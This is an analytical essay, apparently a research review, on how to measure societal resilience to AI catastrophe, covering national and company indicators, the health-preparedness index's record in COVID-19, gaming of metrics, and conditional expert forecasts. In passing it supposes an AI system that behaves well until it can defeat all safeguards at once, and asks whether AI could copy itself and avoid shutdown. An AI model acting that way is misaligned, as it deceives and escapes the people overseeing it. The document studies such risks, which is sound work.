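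Applying the framework to Australia using public data produced some conflicting results. Australia ranked fifth in the world for health system capacity on the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' preparedness for epidemics. Yet it had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6. An international cybersecurity index put Australia in its top tier, as a role model for other countries, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. Both cybersecurity results can be right, because the index mainly measures the laws and institutions countries have set up, while the 15% figure measures what officials actually do.

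Some of the data Gandhi and colleagues used were poor proxies for what they wanted to measure. To estimate the number of cybersecurity professionals, they used the 1.8 million Australian software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, most of whom presumably do not work in security. They also included a grade of B− that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, gave Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents when comparing it with a NATO standard.

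The main difficulty in assessing Australia's resilience was the lack of a baseline. The assessment did not define how resilient a country ought to be or collect the same data for other countries, so it could not establish whether Australia was resilient enough. Many of its sources ranked countries, but a rank only shows how a country compares with others. Australia ranked second in the world for its oversight of research that someone could misuse to make weapons, yet it scored only 50% and did not even require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

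Gandhi and colleagues listed things Australia could probably improve, rather than giving it an overall score. These included medical stockpiles, DNA screening, government cybersecurity and training for chemical and biological attacks. In one small survey, only two of six Queensland hospitals had held such training in the previous year.

The framework covers some kinds of misuse but not loss of control, the scenario that many AI safety researchers fear most. Its developers left out loss of control because they thought nobody had yet defined it well enough to assess a society's readiness for it.

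For some risks, a country may also be the wrong thing to assess. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police, and cost the country more than A$1 billion. The Australian government could have prepared better for an outage, but it had no control over the quality of CrowdStrike's updates.

### A version for companies

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reverses the framework to assess how a company's decisions affect everyone else's ability to withstand failures of AI agents. It uses 16 indicators, most of which come from recommendations by experts at the University of California, Berkeley. Four concern vulnerability, including how much an agent may do without human approval. Four concern coping capacity, including whether someone can stop an agent quickly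 and undo its mistakes. Eight concern adaptive capacity, including outside testing and public reporting of incidents.

The indicators were tried on Microsoft, which publishes an unusually large amount about how it governs AI. Twenty-one of its documents were searched for 306 keywords. The passages found were then read, and the 142 relevant to an indicator were kept.

Simons and colleagues found that Microsoft said the most about measures that also help sell its products, such as giving each agent a verifiable identity, testing what agents can do and supplying AI tools for cyberdefence. It said much less about commitments that could cost the company money, including emergency shutdown, help for people harmed by an agent, and incident disclosure that would let outsiders hold Microsoft to account. They also concluded that Microsoft was increasing society's exposure to AI failures by encouraging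 customers to move from AI assistants to highly autonomous "digital workers".

The trial shows why nobody should grade a company by counting keywords. Risk thresholds had 25 relevant passages, more than any other indicator, but Microsoft had not ruled out deploying models in its highest risk category and promised only further review and mitigations. Another 15 passages were about correcting errors, but when Simons and colleagues read them, they noticed that Microsoft generally used "remediation" to mean fixing security problems, not compensating anyone.

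Like most outside assessments, this one describes what a company has disclosed, not what it does. Simons and colleagues expect companies with similar incentives to have similar gaps, but they examined only Microsoft. They also haven't tested whether other readers would classify the same passages the same way. They suggest testing this, then using incident databases to check whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer or less serious incidents. This would be the fifth step, which neither trial attempted.

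### How well did a preparedness index predict COVID-19?

Researchers have applied that fifth step to the Global Health Security Index, one of the main sources for the Australian trial. Its creators published it in October 2019, just before the pandemic. It rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and on their health systems, international commitments and wider political and economic risks. The United States ranked first and Britain second, and both then suffered very large numbers of deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that, according to most published assessments, the index failed its first real-life test.

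The clearest of these tests is by Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*. They used estimates of infections and deaths in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, which included corrections for cases and deaths that countries had missed. Their analysis had three stages:

1. They adjusted each country's infection rate, and the death rate among infected people, for influences such as age, altitude, season and national income, most of which governments cannot quickly change.
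2. They tested whether 28 measures of preparedness, healthcare, government and society were related to the adjusted rates.
3. They examined whether vaccination and reduced travel might explain the effects of trust and corruption.

When researchers test 28 measures at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect one or two to pass by chance. Bollyky and colleagues therefore used a stricter level of 0.05/28, or about 0.18%.

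Neither the index nor any of its parts was significantly associated with infections or with the death rate among infected people. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all scored poorly but had low rates of infection and of death among those infected.

Trust was a better predictor of infections. Countries where more people trusted the government, or thought that most people can be trusted, had fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues calculated how many infections more trust would have prevented if this relationship were causal. If every country had had at least as much trust in other people as Denmark, the world would have had 40.3% fewer infections (uncertainty range 24.3% to 51.4%). If every country had had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, it would have had 12.9% fewer (5.7% to 17.8%). Among richer countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more of their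 people. Trust had no clear relationship with the death rate among infected people.

### Criticisms of the test

The estimates for trust depend heavily on the assumption that the relationship is causal. People tend to trust one another less in countries with more corruption and inequality, so a campaign that raised trust and changed nothing else might achieve much less than estimated. The first-stage adjustments also left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained.

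Another problem is missing data. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, point out that trust figures were missing for most island countries, which did unusually well. In 2020 and 2021, islands had 64.8 excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan, which had openly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal, compared with 166.5 more in the other 188 places. The difference is large, although the first group has only five places and four of them are islands. A government's decision in early 2020 to exclude or eliminate the virus may have affected deaths more than anything an index could have measured in 2019.

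Studies within single countries give mixed support to the finding about trust. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* links higher trust in other people to fewer COVID-19 deaths. In *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic*, states where people trusted institutions more had fewer excess deaths in the first year, but deaths rose more there in the second and third years. One possible reason is that these states had protected more of their frail residents in the first year, and those residents died later.

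Other evidence supports the index. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, compared each country's excess deaths with the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. Before this adjustment, the correlation between preparedness and deaths across 183 countries was 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. Afterwards it was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths relative to the number their age structure would predict. This relationship remained after adjusting for national income.

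However, it did not appear when they used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*. The GHS Index website also lists the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that helped create the index, among the institutions behind the study. This is a reason to want other researchers to confirm the results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The results for separate parts of the index are more informative than the overall score. In the table, a negative correlation means countries with better scores tended to have fewer deaths, adjusted for age structure.

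| Part of the index | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 (not significant) |

The parts most specific to emergencies had the weakest relationships with deaths, and the strongest of these five relationships was with how well the government works in general. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in 59 countries. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship was weaker when rich countries were compared only with each other, and when emerging economies were. The paper suggests that the index may indicate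 a country's general capacity better than it predicts deaths among similar countries.

The result also depends on when the test is done. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with better scores had more recorded COVID-19 deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 countries with better scores had fewer recorded deaths per person (−0.55). Better record-keeping may explain some of the early results. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries recorded a larger share of their COVID-19 deaths, which made them look worse in simple comparisons. Bollyky and colleagues had tried to correct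 for this, so it affects their results less.

The index seems reasonably good at identifying which countries have capable governments, but poor at predicting which of two similar countries will handle a pandemic better. Bollyky and colleagues note that its purpose was to find gaps in countries' defences, not to predict outcomes. That is a fair point, but finding gaps is useful only if filling them would reduce the harm.

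An AI index that mostly counted laws, strategies and plans could easily have the same weakness. Measuring public trust instead might help with only some AI risks. Trust probably matters in a pandemic because millions of people have to change their behaviour. It might matter as much after an AI-assisted biological attack, but hardly at all if a company lost control of a model inside its own laboratory.

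### When an indicator becomes a target

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them to control people's behaviour. In the 2000s, for example, the government told English emergency departments to deal with nearly all patients within four hours of arrival. In 2006, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described patients waiting in ambulances outside hospitals because the four hours did not start until they entered the building. This made the hospitals' figures look better without helping those patients.

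Measures of AI risk could go wrong in the same way. A company that knew which keywords an assessor would search for could add them to its next report. A government could pass a law on DNA screening without employing anyone to enforce it. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use their framework to decide which countries need stronger safeguards on a model. If resilient countries got less restricted models, governments would have a reason to exaggerate their resilience. A good score might also lead a developer to relax safeguards that were protecting people in other countries, since attackers can strike from abroad.

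The best protection against gaming is to choose indicators that are hard to improve without improving the condition itself. For example, an assessor could test DNA screening by placing suspicious orders instead of checking whether the law requires screening. In 2023, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included the biologist Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with official approval, and 36 sent them. A supplier that does not know when such a test is coming can do well only by screening its orders properly.

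Assessors could also keep some indicators secret or change them every year. This would make cheating harder, but it would make results harder to compare from year to year, and companies would complain that they did not know what the assessors wanted.

### Testing without a catastrophe

Bollyky and colleagues could test a preparedness index because the same virus reached 177 countries and some did much better than others. No AI catastrophe has happened, so no such data exist for AI. Even a catastrophe that left survivors might not provide them, because if every country suffered equally, there would be no differences in outcome to compare with their scores.

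Researchers therefore have to use less serious events, such as near misses. Suppose an attack causes a disaster only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. In 1,000 attacks, all three would fail about once, and only two would fail about 27 times. A researcher could use those 27 near misses to find out whether companies with better scores have stronger safeguards, probably before any disaster had happened.

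The calculation is unreliable if the safeguards tend to fail together, which might happen if an AI system behaved well until it could defeat all three at once. Near misses are therefore more useful for estimating the risk of accidents and ordinary attacks than the risk of deception by a very capable system.

Incidents can be counted only if people report them. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. AI companies share much less. Simons and colleagues found Microsoft's disclosure of incidents thin and inconsistent. The company said AI malfunctions had caused no "incident-level events" in 2024, but it was unclear what would have counted as one.

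Smaller incidents can test an index much as COVID-19 did. The CrowdStrike outage hit organisations in many countries on the same day, so researchers could check whether those with better scores for coping capacity recovered faster. But an organisation that copes well when one supplier fails may depend on help that would not be available if many suppliers failed at once. COVID-19 is only a partial test of readiness for a biological attack, because an attacker could choose a deadlier pathogen and release it in several cities at the same time.

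A third option is to hold crisis exercises, in which officials act out their response to an imaginary disaster. In October 2016, Britain held one called Exercise Cygnus, about a severe influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not good enough to cope. The exercise was a better guide to Britain's preparedness than the Global Health Security Index, which ranked the country second in the world three years later.

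In the study by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, countries that scored well for exercising their plans had almost as many deaths as others. This may be because an index can easily record that an exercise took place, but not whether anyone fixed the problems it uncovered. The share of those problems that a government fixed within a year would be a more useful indicator. Exercises also test only what their organisers think of. This is a serious limitation for AI, because nobody knows exactly what a loss of control would look like.

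### The state of resilience efforts

Governments and companies have started to fund measures that would make societies more resilient to AI, but they have little evidence about which ones work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts these measures by when they help. In a cyberattack, for example, requiring a second form of identification helps an organisation resist. Separating its networks helps it absorb the attack, because some parts keep running while others are down. Offline backups help it recover without paying a ransom. Reporting the incident afterwards helps others adapt.

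A weakness in one sector can disrupt others. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. Scoring each sector separately would not show this dependence, and the airports might have scored very well.

AI can also help with defence, for instance by finding security flaws before attackers do, but the same tools can help attackers. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A count of defensive AI tools would therefore be a poor indicator of resilience unless someone also checked what attackers could do with them.

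Resilience benefits everyone a little, so few people have a strong reason to pay for it. Bengio and colleagues list several commitments:

- $50 million from OpenAI for purposes such as AI literacy and economic opportunity;
- $10 million from Anthropic for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects;
- $2 million from Microsoft and OpenAI for a joint resilience fund;
- up to £4 million in grants from Britain's AI Security Institute.

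Together these come to about $67 million, or 0.2% of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. Much of that $67 million is for economic and educational projects that would do little to limit a catastrophe. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes it will support.

Spending is a weak indicator because it measures effort, not results. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that any of these measures work against AI risks, and most of their examples come from other kinds of disaster. They see collecting data on how prepared societies are now as one way to improve the evidence, and Gandhi and colleagues found the same gap in Australia. If a health ministry pays for better backups without first recording how long its hospitals take to recover from an attack, it will not be able to tell in five years whether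 the money made a difference.

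## How much would the risk change if a condition improved?

A government that could measure safety culture perfectly would still not know how much to spend on improving it. It would also need to know how far the chance of catastrophe would fall. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposed a measure of this, which compares a condition's present level with the best level anyone could achieve:

contribution = total existential risk at the present level − total existential risk at the best achievable level

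A matching measure uses the worst level:

potential harm = total existential risk at the worst level − total existential risk at the present level

The effect of improving a condition can differ greatly from the effect of losing it. In a country whose courts already restrain the government well, improving them further may achieve little, while losing them could be disastrous, so the sensible policy there is to protect them.

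Ord took the idea from public health, where researchers estimate how much illness would disappear if, say, nobody smoked. Suppose 20% of people smoke and smokers get lung cancer 15 times as often as everyone else. If the rate among non-smokers is r, the average rate is 0.8r + 0.2 × 15r, or 3.8r. If nobody smoked, the average would fall to r, so about 74% of lung cancer would disappear.

Ord's own example is war between great powers. In *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at one in six, or 16.7%. If removing great-power war cut this risk by a tenth, it would fall by 1.7 percentage points, to 15%. Ord thinks asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural risks together come to about 1 in 10,000, so great-power war would contribute more than 150 times as much. The measure is useful mainly because it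 puts conditions and direct threats on the same scale.

The figure of a tenth is Ord's judgement, but readers can work out what it implies. If a great-power war has a 25% chance of happening this century, the existential risk would have to be 15% without a war and about 21.7% with one. Readers who find that gap too large or too small have a reason to change the estimate.

It is also unclear how to reach the "best achievable" level of some conditions. Nobody knows how to abolish war, for example. *A critique of The Precipice*, by four participants in a training programme, says Ord hardly tries to estimate the tractability of different risks, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. Comparing conditions only by how much risk they contribute leaves out tractability too. Suppose one condition contributes 6 points of risk, and a billion dollars would close 1% of the distance to its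 best level. Another contributes only 1 point, but the same money would close 20% of the distance. If risk falls in proportion, the money would reduce it by 0.06 points in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

### The same numbers, with and without an effect

Imagine that catastrophe has a 10% chance overall, and that the condition is trust between AI developers. There is a 30% chance that trust will be good when it matters, and the risk is then only 4%. The risk when trust is poor, r, has to make the average come out right:

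0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × r = 10%

This gives r = 12.6%. Guaranteeing good trust would therefore lower the risk by 6 percentage points, and guaranteeing poor trust would raise it by 2.6. Most real programmes would have a smaller effect. One that raised the chance of good trust from 30% to 40% would lower the risk by a tenth of the gap between 12.6% and 4%, or about 0.9 points.

This assumes that good trust causes the lower risk. Suppose instead that trust has no effect, and that AI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard to control.

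| | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that trust is good | 50% | 10% |
| Risk if trust is good | 1% | 19% |
| Risk if trust is poor | 1% | 19% |

In this version, developers trust each other more when AI is easy to control, perhaps because they have fewer frightening incidents to blame on one another. Trust is good 30% of the time, and AI is easy to control in five-sixths of those cases. The risk is therefore 4% when trust is good and 12.6% when it is poor. These numbers all match the first version, but here a treaty that created perfect trust would not reduce the risk.

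Epidemiologists call this confounding. In notation introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(catastrophe | good trust) is the risk when we observe good trust, and P(catastrophe | do(good trust)) is the risk after someone brings it about. Someone deciding where to spend money needs the second.

Confounding can also hide a real benefit. If governments regulate AI most strictly when it looks most dangerous, strict regulation will tend to coincide with high risk, even if the regulation reduces that risk.

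### Why contributions do not add up

Suppose a catastrophe happens if and only if a company's safety culture and the government's oversight are both bad. If each has an independent 50% chance of being bad, the risk is 25%. Fixing either one would remove the entire risk, a reduction of 25 percentage points. Adding the two reductions would give 50 points, twice the risk that exists.

Once someone has fixed one of the two conditions, fixing the other doesn't reduce the risk any further while the first fix holds. The best plan is to start with whichever is cheaper to fix, then perhaps fix the other in case the first fix fails.

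Now suppose that either bad condition can cause a catastrophe on its own. The risk is 75% when both are present. Fixing one lowers it by 25 points to 50%, and fixing the other removes the remaining 50 points. Someone who judged each fix separately would underestimate the benefit of fixing both, and might stop after the first even though the second would reduce the risk more.

Real cases probably include both patterns. Safety culture and government oversight resemble the first when either alone could stop a dangerous release. Careless developers and a power-hungry ruler look more like the second, since each could cause a disaster without the other.

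Conditions also affect one another. If fierce competition damages safety culture, some of the risk from competition comes through that damage, and adding the effects of the two conditions counts it twice. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes how people can disagree about this without noticing. One person may treat several questions as signs of a single thing, such as "institutional competence", so that the answer to one makes the others nearly redundant, while another may treat each question as separate. They could give the same answer to every question and still disagree about how much risk would remain after a broad reform.

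Ranking conditions by how much each contributes to the risk can help someone choose which to improve first. The ranking needs to be recalculated after each improvement, and the contributions should never be added together.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

A conditional forecast is a probability for one event given that another does or does not happen. The 4% and 12.6% in the trust example are invented conditional forecasts. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to collect real ones about AI for the Forecasting Research Institute.

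The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, and then named events, at least 10% likely, that would change this probability a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, most with precise rules for deciding the outcome.

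Eight superforecasters scored the questions. They first spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. Eleven experts also answered parts of the shortlist. The experts' average probability of extinction was 16.8%, and the superforecasters' was 0.25%.

The score is called value of information, and it measures how much the answer to a question should reduce someone's uncertainty, on average. For a probability p, the uncertainty is

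H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. The value of information is H now minus the average H after learning the answer. McCaslin and colleagues divide it by H now, so a score of 100% would mean that the answer settles whether extinction will happen.

In the trust example, H is 0.469 at a risk of 10%. It falls to 0.242 if trust turns out to be good and rises to 0.546 if trust turns out to be poor. The weighted average of these two values is 0.455, so learning whether trust is good or poor removes about 3% of the uncertainty on average.

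That figure is small, but it would have ranked third among the 23 questions that the superforecasters scored in detail. Thirteen of these came from the interviews, and the other ten were popular AI questions from two forecasting websites, such as whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess. Among questions due to be answered by about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions. For later questions, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

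The ninefold result shows that asking experts what would change their minds produces better questions than picking popular ones. But it compares small numbers, because the average 2030 question from the interviews removed only about 1.2% of the superforecasters' uncertainty.

### How questions about institutions scored

A few of the questions concerned societal conditions. For each of these, the table shows the average share of uncertainty that knowing the answer would remove, and how much a "yes" would multiply the probability of extinction.

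| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 6.34% (×23) | Not asked |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high and experts think alignment is hard, but politicians pay little attention to safety | 0.54% (×1.3) | 10.19% (×4.2) |
| By 2030, there is an AI arms race with no dominant country or company | 0.26% (×1.0) | 0.37% (×1.1) |
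| By 2050, giving by the richest Americans collapses, corruption rises sharply or autocracy spreads | 0.26% (×1.0) | 0.25% (×0.9) |

The first two scored well with at least one group. Each combines a societal failure with something else alarming in itself, either a million deaths or a very difficult technical problem, so nobody can tell from the scores how much of the change came from the societal failure.

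The other two questions are closer to being about society alone, and they scored badly. This is mild evidence against the idea that such conditions matter a lot, but the questions are crude. Charitable giving is only distantly related to decisions about AI. The arms race question could resolve as "yes" because private investment was huge and the second-largest technology company was nearly as valuable as the first, which might happen without anyone cutting a safety test. The detailed survey had no question directly about safety culture inside companies.

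Value of information also differs from Ord's measure, sometimes by a lot. In the first version of the trust example, good trust removes 60% of the risk, and in the second it removes none. Value of information is about 3% in both, because it measures how well trust predicts catastrophe. McCaslin and colleagues say they neither limited their trees to causal links nor asked the experts about causes.

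Value of information can also be very low for a condition whose improvement would greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the overall risk is 10% and a worldwide treaty would eliminate it, but the treaty has only a 1% chance of happening. By Ord's measure, the lack of a treaty contributes all 10 percentage points. Its value of information is only about 0.3%, because the treaty almost certainly won't happen and confirming that would tell us little. Value of information therefore suits people deciding what to monitor, but it could badly mislead campaigners deciding what to change.

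Both groups gave their highest 2030 score to a question about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections, the internet or the like. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that the experts were more than twice as worried if this "warning shot" happened as if it didn't. Such an event would be a sign that AI was dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they may have expected a weak response to this kind of event. In its other study, worried participants said that a series of warning shots with many deaths or great damage would lower their estimates, mostly because of how people would react. A conditional forecast therefore reflects both what an event reveals about AI and how people respond to it.

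### Eight weeks of argument

For that other study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts, and the concerned group had 11 experts. For eight weeks in 2023 they read, argued online and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

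The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the project's arguments were not the reason for their changes. The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

The researchers also calculated how much each question should reduce the disagreement by the time its answer is known. The median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant differed by 22.7 points. The expected reduction from one of the best questions was about 1.2 points, or 5%. Another strong question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would shift their views.

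A small figure was likely from the start, because if both groups had expected some event in 2030 to bring their views closer, their views would already have moved closer. The answers to several questions together might close more of the gap, but the study did not measure how much those answers would overlap.

One of the main disagreements between the concerned group and the sceptics was how adequately society would respond to dangerous AI. They also disagreed about how long society would have to respond. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. But the groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. A sceptic could therefore think that institutions matter enormously but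 see little urgency in improving them.

### How much weight can these forecasts bear?

The panels are too small to rank conditions. *Conditional Trees* found no statistically significant differences between the average scores of individual questions after correcting for multiple comparisons. A single person's answer could determine the order. One superforecaster thought the warning shot about bank accounts and elections had a 0.5% chance of happening, but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25%. Without it, the question's average among superforecasters would have been about 0.5% instead of 3.55%.

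The same people also gave different answers at different times. The superforecasters' quick scores for the 2030 questions had a correlation of only 0.03 with their slower ones two months later. Everyone at first scored a question about AI revenue at zero, but it later ranked second. Some of the wording had changed and the second attempt was more careful, but a reliable measure should produce more consistent scores.

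In a follow-up survey designed to account for interactions, seven superforecasters estimated the risk for every combination of four alarming events. They thought extinction would be 10.7 times as likely as at present if all four happened and 0.3 times as likely if none did. Their average risk estimate before considering any combination was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey, partly because two of them had raised their estimates about fourfold. That change is larger than the effect they attributed to most of the individual questions.

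Some of the difficulty is mathematical. Suppose someone gives extinction a 1% chance, considers an event 50% likely, and puts the risk of extinction after that event at 5%. These estimates are inconsistent, because the scenario in which the event happens contributes 2.5% (50% × 5%), more than the 1% total. Forecasters often made this mistake at first, and the survey software had to prompt them to revise.

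Long-range forecasts are also hard to trust. *A critique of The Precipice* overstates the problem when it says that there is no evidence of forecasting being useful more than about five years ahead. McCaslin and colleagues cite later research by Philip Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of question, though they did much worse over 25 years than over two. But those questions concerned events with some history, and AI-caused extinction has none. Even forecasts about AI over a few years have been badly wrong, including the Olympiad predictions.

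When the 2030 questions resolve, researchers can check whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. This will test whether the forecasters know their own reasoning, but not whether that reasoning is right. Also, only one of the two conditional forecasts for each question will ever apply. If trust turns out to be poor, for example, nobody will observe what would have happened if it had been good.

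Better wording could solve part of the problem. The Delphi survey of late 2025 asked experts what pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks would achieve. Confounding is less of a concern with this question because it asks about the effect of an intervention. If the survey had also specified the efforts, the 9.6-point fall in the experts' estimate for competition between developers would be close to what Ord's measure requires for that one risk, although it would still be an opinion.

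Researchers could also practise on outcomes that arrive quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried conditional trees on baseball games, where forecasters find out within hours whether they were right. For AI, forecasters could estimate how many incidents companies will report next year with and without a particular whistleblowing rule. Accurate forecasts would give some reason to trust the method, though less reason to trust it on extinction.

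For now, the forecasts are most useful for identifying what people disagree about and what they should watch. The forecasts are too weak to justify a plan that makes sense only if improving some condition would lower the risk by 6 percentage points rather than 1.

### Evidence from natural experiments

In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control changes a condition for some people but not for others like them. In a classic example from London in 1854, two companies supplied water to the same streets, and one had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. John Snow, a doctor, found 37 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by that company and 315 per 10,000 supplied by the other. The two groups of customers were otherwise much alike, so confounding was unlikely to explain the difference.

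Jones and Olken used the deaths of national leaders to study economic growth, and those deaths provide a similar test for concentrated power. American banking provides one for companies that cannot pay for the damage they do. Before the Great Depression, shareholders of a failed bank in some states could lose only what they had invested, while in others they could owe roughly that amount again. The economist Richard Grossman reported in 2001 that banks under the stricter rule generally took fewer risks, except during periods of widespread financial distress.

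Studies like these are much better than forecasts at showing that a condition has an effect, and they can also estimate the effect's size with a meaningful margin of error. But they measure effects on bank failures or economic growth, and effects on catastrophes may differ in size. Grossman's exception is a reason for caution, since the rule apparently stopped helping when banks were in the most trouble.

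There have been few natural experiments in AI so far. For example, California and New York have different reporting deadlines, but the same few developers operate in both states, so there is no separate group to compare. Smaller companies that use AI may be better subjects for natural experiments, because there are thousands of them and laws will start to apply to them at different times.

### Evidence from near misses

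Near misses, by contrast, involve the right kind of disaster, but there is nothing to compare them with. Wiblin and colleagues recount a US airman's claim that a lieutenant refused to abort a nuclear missile launch during a false alarm in 1962. Two airmen from another site reportedly ran through a tunnel with orders to shoot the lieutenant if the refusal continued. If the story is true, the outcome depended on people at one site being able to stop a mistake at another. During the Cuban missile crisis of the same year, Kennedy and Khrushchev found communication so slow and difficult that they set up a direct link afterwards.

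These cases suggest which conditions might matter, but estimating how much they matter takes some guesswork. Suppose a rivalry produces ten serious false alarms, each with a 5% chance of starting a war. The chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If better communication cut the chance per alarm to 1%, the overall chance would fall to just under 10%. Historians can count the alarms, but the 5% and the 1% are judgements, and nearly all of the 30-point reduction depends on them. Historians may also underestimate the danger, because they can study only the alarms that humanity survived.

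A near miss can also show whether an organisation learns. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British laboratory through a badly maintained pipe. The laboratory repaired the pipe and regained its licence, but the virus leaked again two weeks later. Two leaks so close together are better evidence of how safe the laboratory was than either leak alone. But they don't show how much a better safety culture would have helped with a deadlier virus.

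The three kinds of evidence can be combined, as long as readers can see which step is weakest. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and a natural experiment among ordinary companies finds that protecting whistleblowers cuts serious incidents by 20%. Investigators of near misses conclude that some catastrophes would begin with the kind of problem that employees notice and report. Forecasters then have to estimate what share would begin that way. If they estimate half, and the 20% reduction also applies to those catastrophes, protecting whistleblowers lowers the risk by 0.5 × 20% × 10%, or 1 percentage point. If the share could be anywhere from a tenth to nine-tenths, the reduction is between 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points.

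That range is wide, but the superforecasters and the experts differ even more about the risk itself. The same protection would lower the risk by 0.005 to 0.045 percentage points if the starting risk were the superforecasters' 0.25% instead of 10%, and by 0.3 to 3 points if it were the experts' 16.8%.
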